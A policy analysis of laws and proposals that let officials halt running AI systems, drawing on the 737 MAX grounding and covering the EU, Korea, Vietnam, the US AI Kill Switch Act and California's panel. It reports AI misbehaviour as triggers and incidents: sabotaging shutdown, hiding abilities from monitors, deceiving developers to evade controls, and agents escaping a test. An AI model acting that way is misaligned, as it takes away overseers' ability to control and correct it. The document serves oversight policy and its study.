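Aviation regulators had workable answers to all five questions when a second 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. China grounded the model on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. The FAA could ban flights immediately under an existing law, without asking a court. It acted on preliminary evidence, long before investigators had established the cause.

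The aircraft's return depended on evidence that Boeing had dealt with the danger. The FAA set no date for it and did not have to wait for the accident investigations to finish. The agency lifted the ban in November 2020, after about 20 months, and required airlines to complete specified corrections to each aircraft, including new software, before flying it again. Pilots also received new training.

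The FAA was the last of the main regulators to act, but its delay mattered less because other regulators could ban the aircraft from their own airspace. This was similar to letting any of several officials order a stop. However, the regulators did not act independently, since each could see what the others had done.

AI regulators would find it hard to copy this process. Airlines have their own engineers and flight data, so they can challenge a manufacturer's account, and independent investigators can check it. Perez points out that banks and hospitals usually cannot inspect the AI models they use, and regulators are only beginning to develop the ability to evaluate them. For now, all of them depend heavily on what developers tell them.

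### Laws already passed

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none of those seven is complete.

The count somewhat understates what the law provides. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or corporate commitments, which are mostly voluntary. Without these two groups, the count is seven out of eighteen. Perez also left out laws on particular activities, such as a Texas law that lets the state suspend an unsafe automated vehicle's permission to operate. But the seven still have the gaps he found.

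Three of the seven provide for stopping an AI system while it is running.

| Law | Who may stop the system | On what evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The person overseeing it for the organisation that uses it | Mostly left to the organisation | Mainly the provider's, since it writes the instructions for use |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The company, at the request of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The agency's |
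| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | The developer or provider, or a state agency that orders a suspension | A serious incident | The company's, which the agency verifies |

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state", a term the Act does not define. An organisation that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use. No public authority may press the button, but a national authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, and can give it up to 15 working days to comply. That may be adequate for biased hiring software, but it is far too slow for an agent that acts every few seconds.

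The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The European Commission can separately make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In Korea, a company must shut its system down when an agency asks, unless it has good cause to refuse. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the means to do so. A company without a working off switch might cite that as good cause. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because every central agency holds it and none is in charge. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

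Vietnam's law divides responsibility more clearly. Developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the state can require a suspension or recall if necessary. For most systems, however, the power applies only after something has gone wrong.

None of the instruments Perez examined covers the servers, processors or power supply an agent runs on, and none specifies who may approve a restart or on what evidence. China's 2026 rules on humanlike chatbots require a company to keep the relevant records if it stops its service because of a major security threat. Those records would help whoever decides whether to restart the service.

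No AI law in the United States gives officials the power to halt a running system. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Neither law specifies how officials should respond to these reports. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying development or release, but not for halting a model that is already running.

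### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to give the US government such a power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in Lieu's draft of 13 July, applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

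Each covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, would write the detailed rules, which could include milder measures such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving a service to a backup.

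The Secretary could order a company to act after any of these incidents:

- the system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

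The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then verify this. A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day, so the fine alone might not force it to stop. But the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

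The bill is strongest on what companies must be able to halt. It requires the Secretary to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither has a vote, so one official decides without the benefit of the two-of-three rule. The bill also has no rule on when a system may resume.

If the bill counts each model as a separate system, it would not cover a new model, however dangerous, because the model would have earned nothing in the previous year. The bill also appears not to cover a company that only publishes a model's weights for download. The Secretary could correct both problems in the annual updates to the definitions that the bill would require.

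The draft also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors introduced the bill in response to the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), an article on Lieu's website. That break-in began in a test, so the exclusion might cover it. But the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a court might decide that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. Congress could settle this by limiting the exclusion to incidents whose effects stay inside the test.

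PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, listed 11 cosponsors for the bill by 5 October, two of them Republicans, and no roll-call votes. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### California's second attempt

In 2024 California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training, the model itself, and every version under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

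In November 2026, a panel appointed by Newsom recommended letting California officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also wants developers to show that they can shut down their models, and wants to shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The state already requires disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

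Giving the company a chance to act first should prevent some unnecessary orders, since the company usually knows more about its system. But an agent could do serious damage while officials waited for a refusal. A law could avoid this by setting a short deadline and treating silence as a refusal.

The panel's recommendations deal more fully than the federal bill with whose knowledge should be relied on. The panel recommended that the state license independent auditors and consider assigning them to companies, instead of letting companies hire their own. A staff member at METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The panel also recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know about a danger the company has not reported.

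The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

### Objections to shutdown laws

A country's stop orders bind only the people and companies its courts can reach. A US order might force an American company to withdraw its model worldwide, as the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic did, but it could not recall copies that people abroad had already downloaded. International cooperation can help, but it is often voluntary. When the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, security companies and internet registries worked together to contain it. Perez quotes a participant who said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

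Researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews their authorisation. This control would still apply after a processor was exported, and it is a fail-safe default because the processor stops if nobody acts. It would give whoever renewed the authorisation great power over foreign users. The control would not affect processors already in use without it.

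A government could also abuse a domestic shutdown power, for example by exaggerating an incident to punish a company it dislikes. A supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act can reply that the June restrictions happened without a dedicated law, so leaving the power undefined does not prevent abuse. The Act would at least require a qualifying incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress.

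The bill gives companies a weak right of appeal. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. Freedom of information requests would not cover non-public information that companies submit, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge the government's case.

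Court review might not restrain a determined government. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster in 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the order as too broad, so the department withdrew it and issued a new one with the same effect. An appeals court later held that this did not violate the first ruling. Perez proposes that emergency AI orders give reasons, state the conditions for a restart, and expire after a short time unless the government shows again that they are necessary. An expiry date would protect a company even if the courts were slow.

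Businesses may also hesitate to use AI that the government can switch off. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised this concern about the federal bill. A supporter quoted by Ted Lieu's office replied that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release them faster and win customers in higher-stakes markets. This is plausible for customers worried about faulty agents, but it does not help a hospital worried about losing a working agent because someone else misused it. An order that suspends only the dangerous pattern of use would be better for the hospital, as would a tested backup.

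A shutdown law might reassure people without making them safer. A study that Perez cites found that pilots abandon only about 3% of landings that are unstable enough to require it, although they have the authority and the means. But Perez's incidents suggest that AI agents mostly go unstopped because people lack the technical means, which a duty to build an off switch would address. The California panel's proposal to make developers demonstrate their off switches would expose some that don't work. The federal draft requires an audit only after a company reports that it has carried out a shutdown order, by which time a faulty switch may already have let the harm continue.
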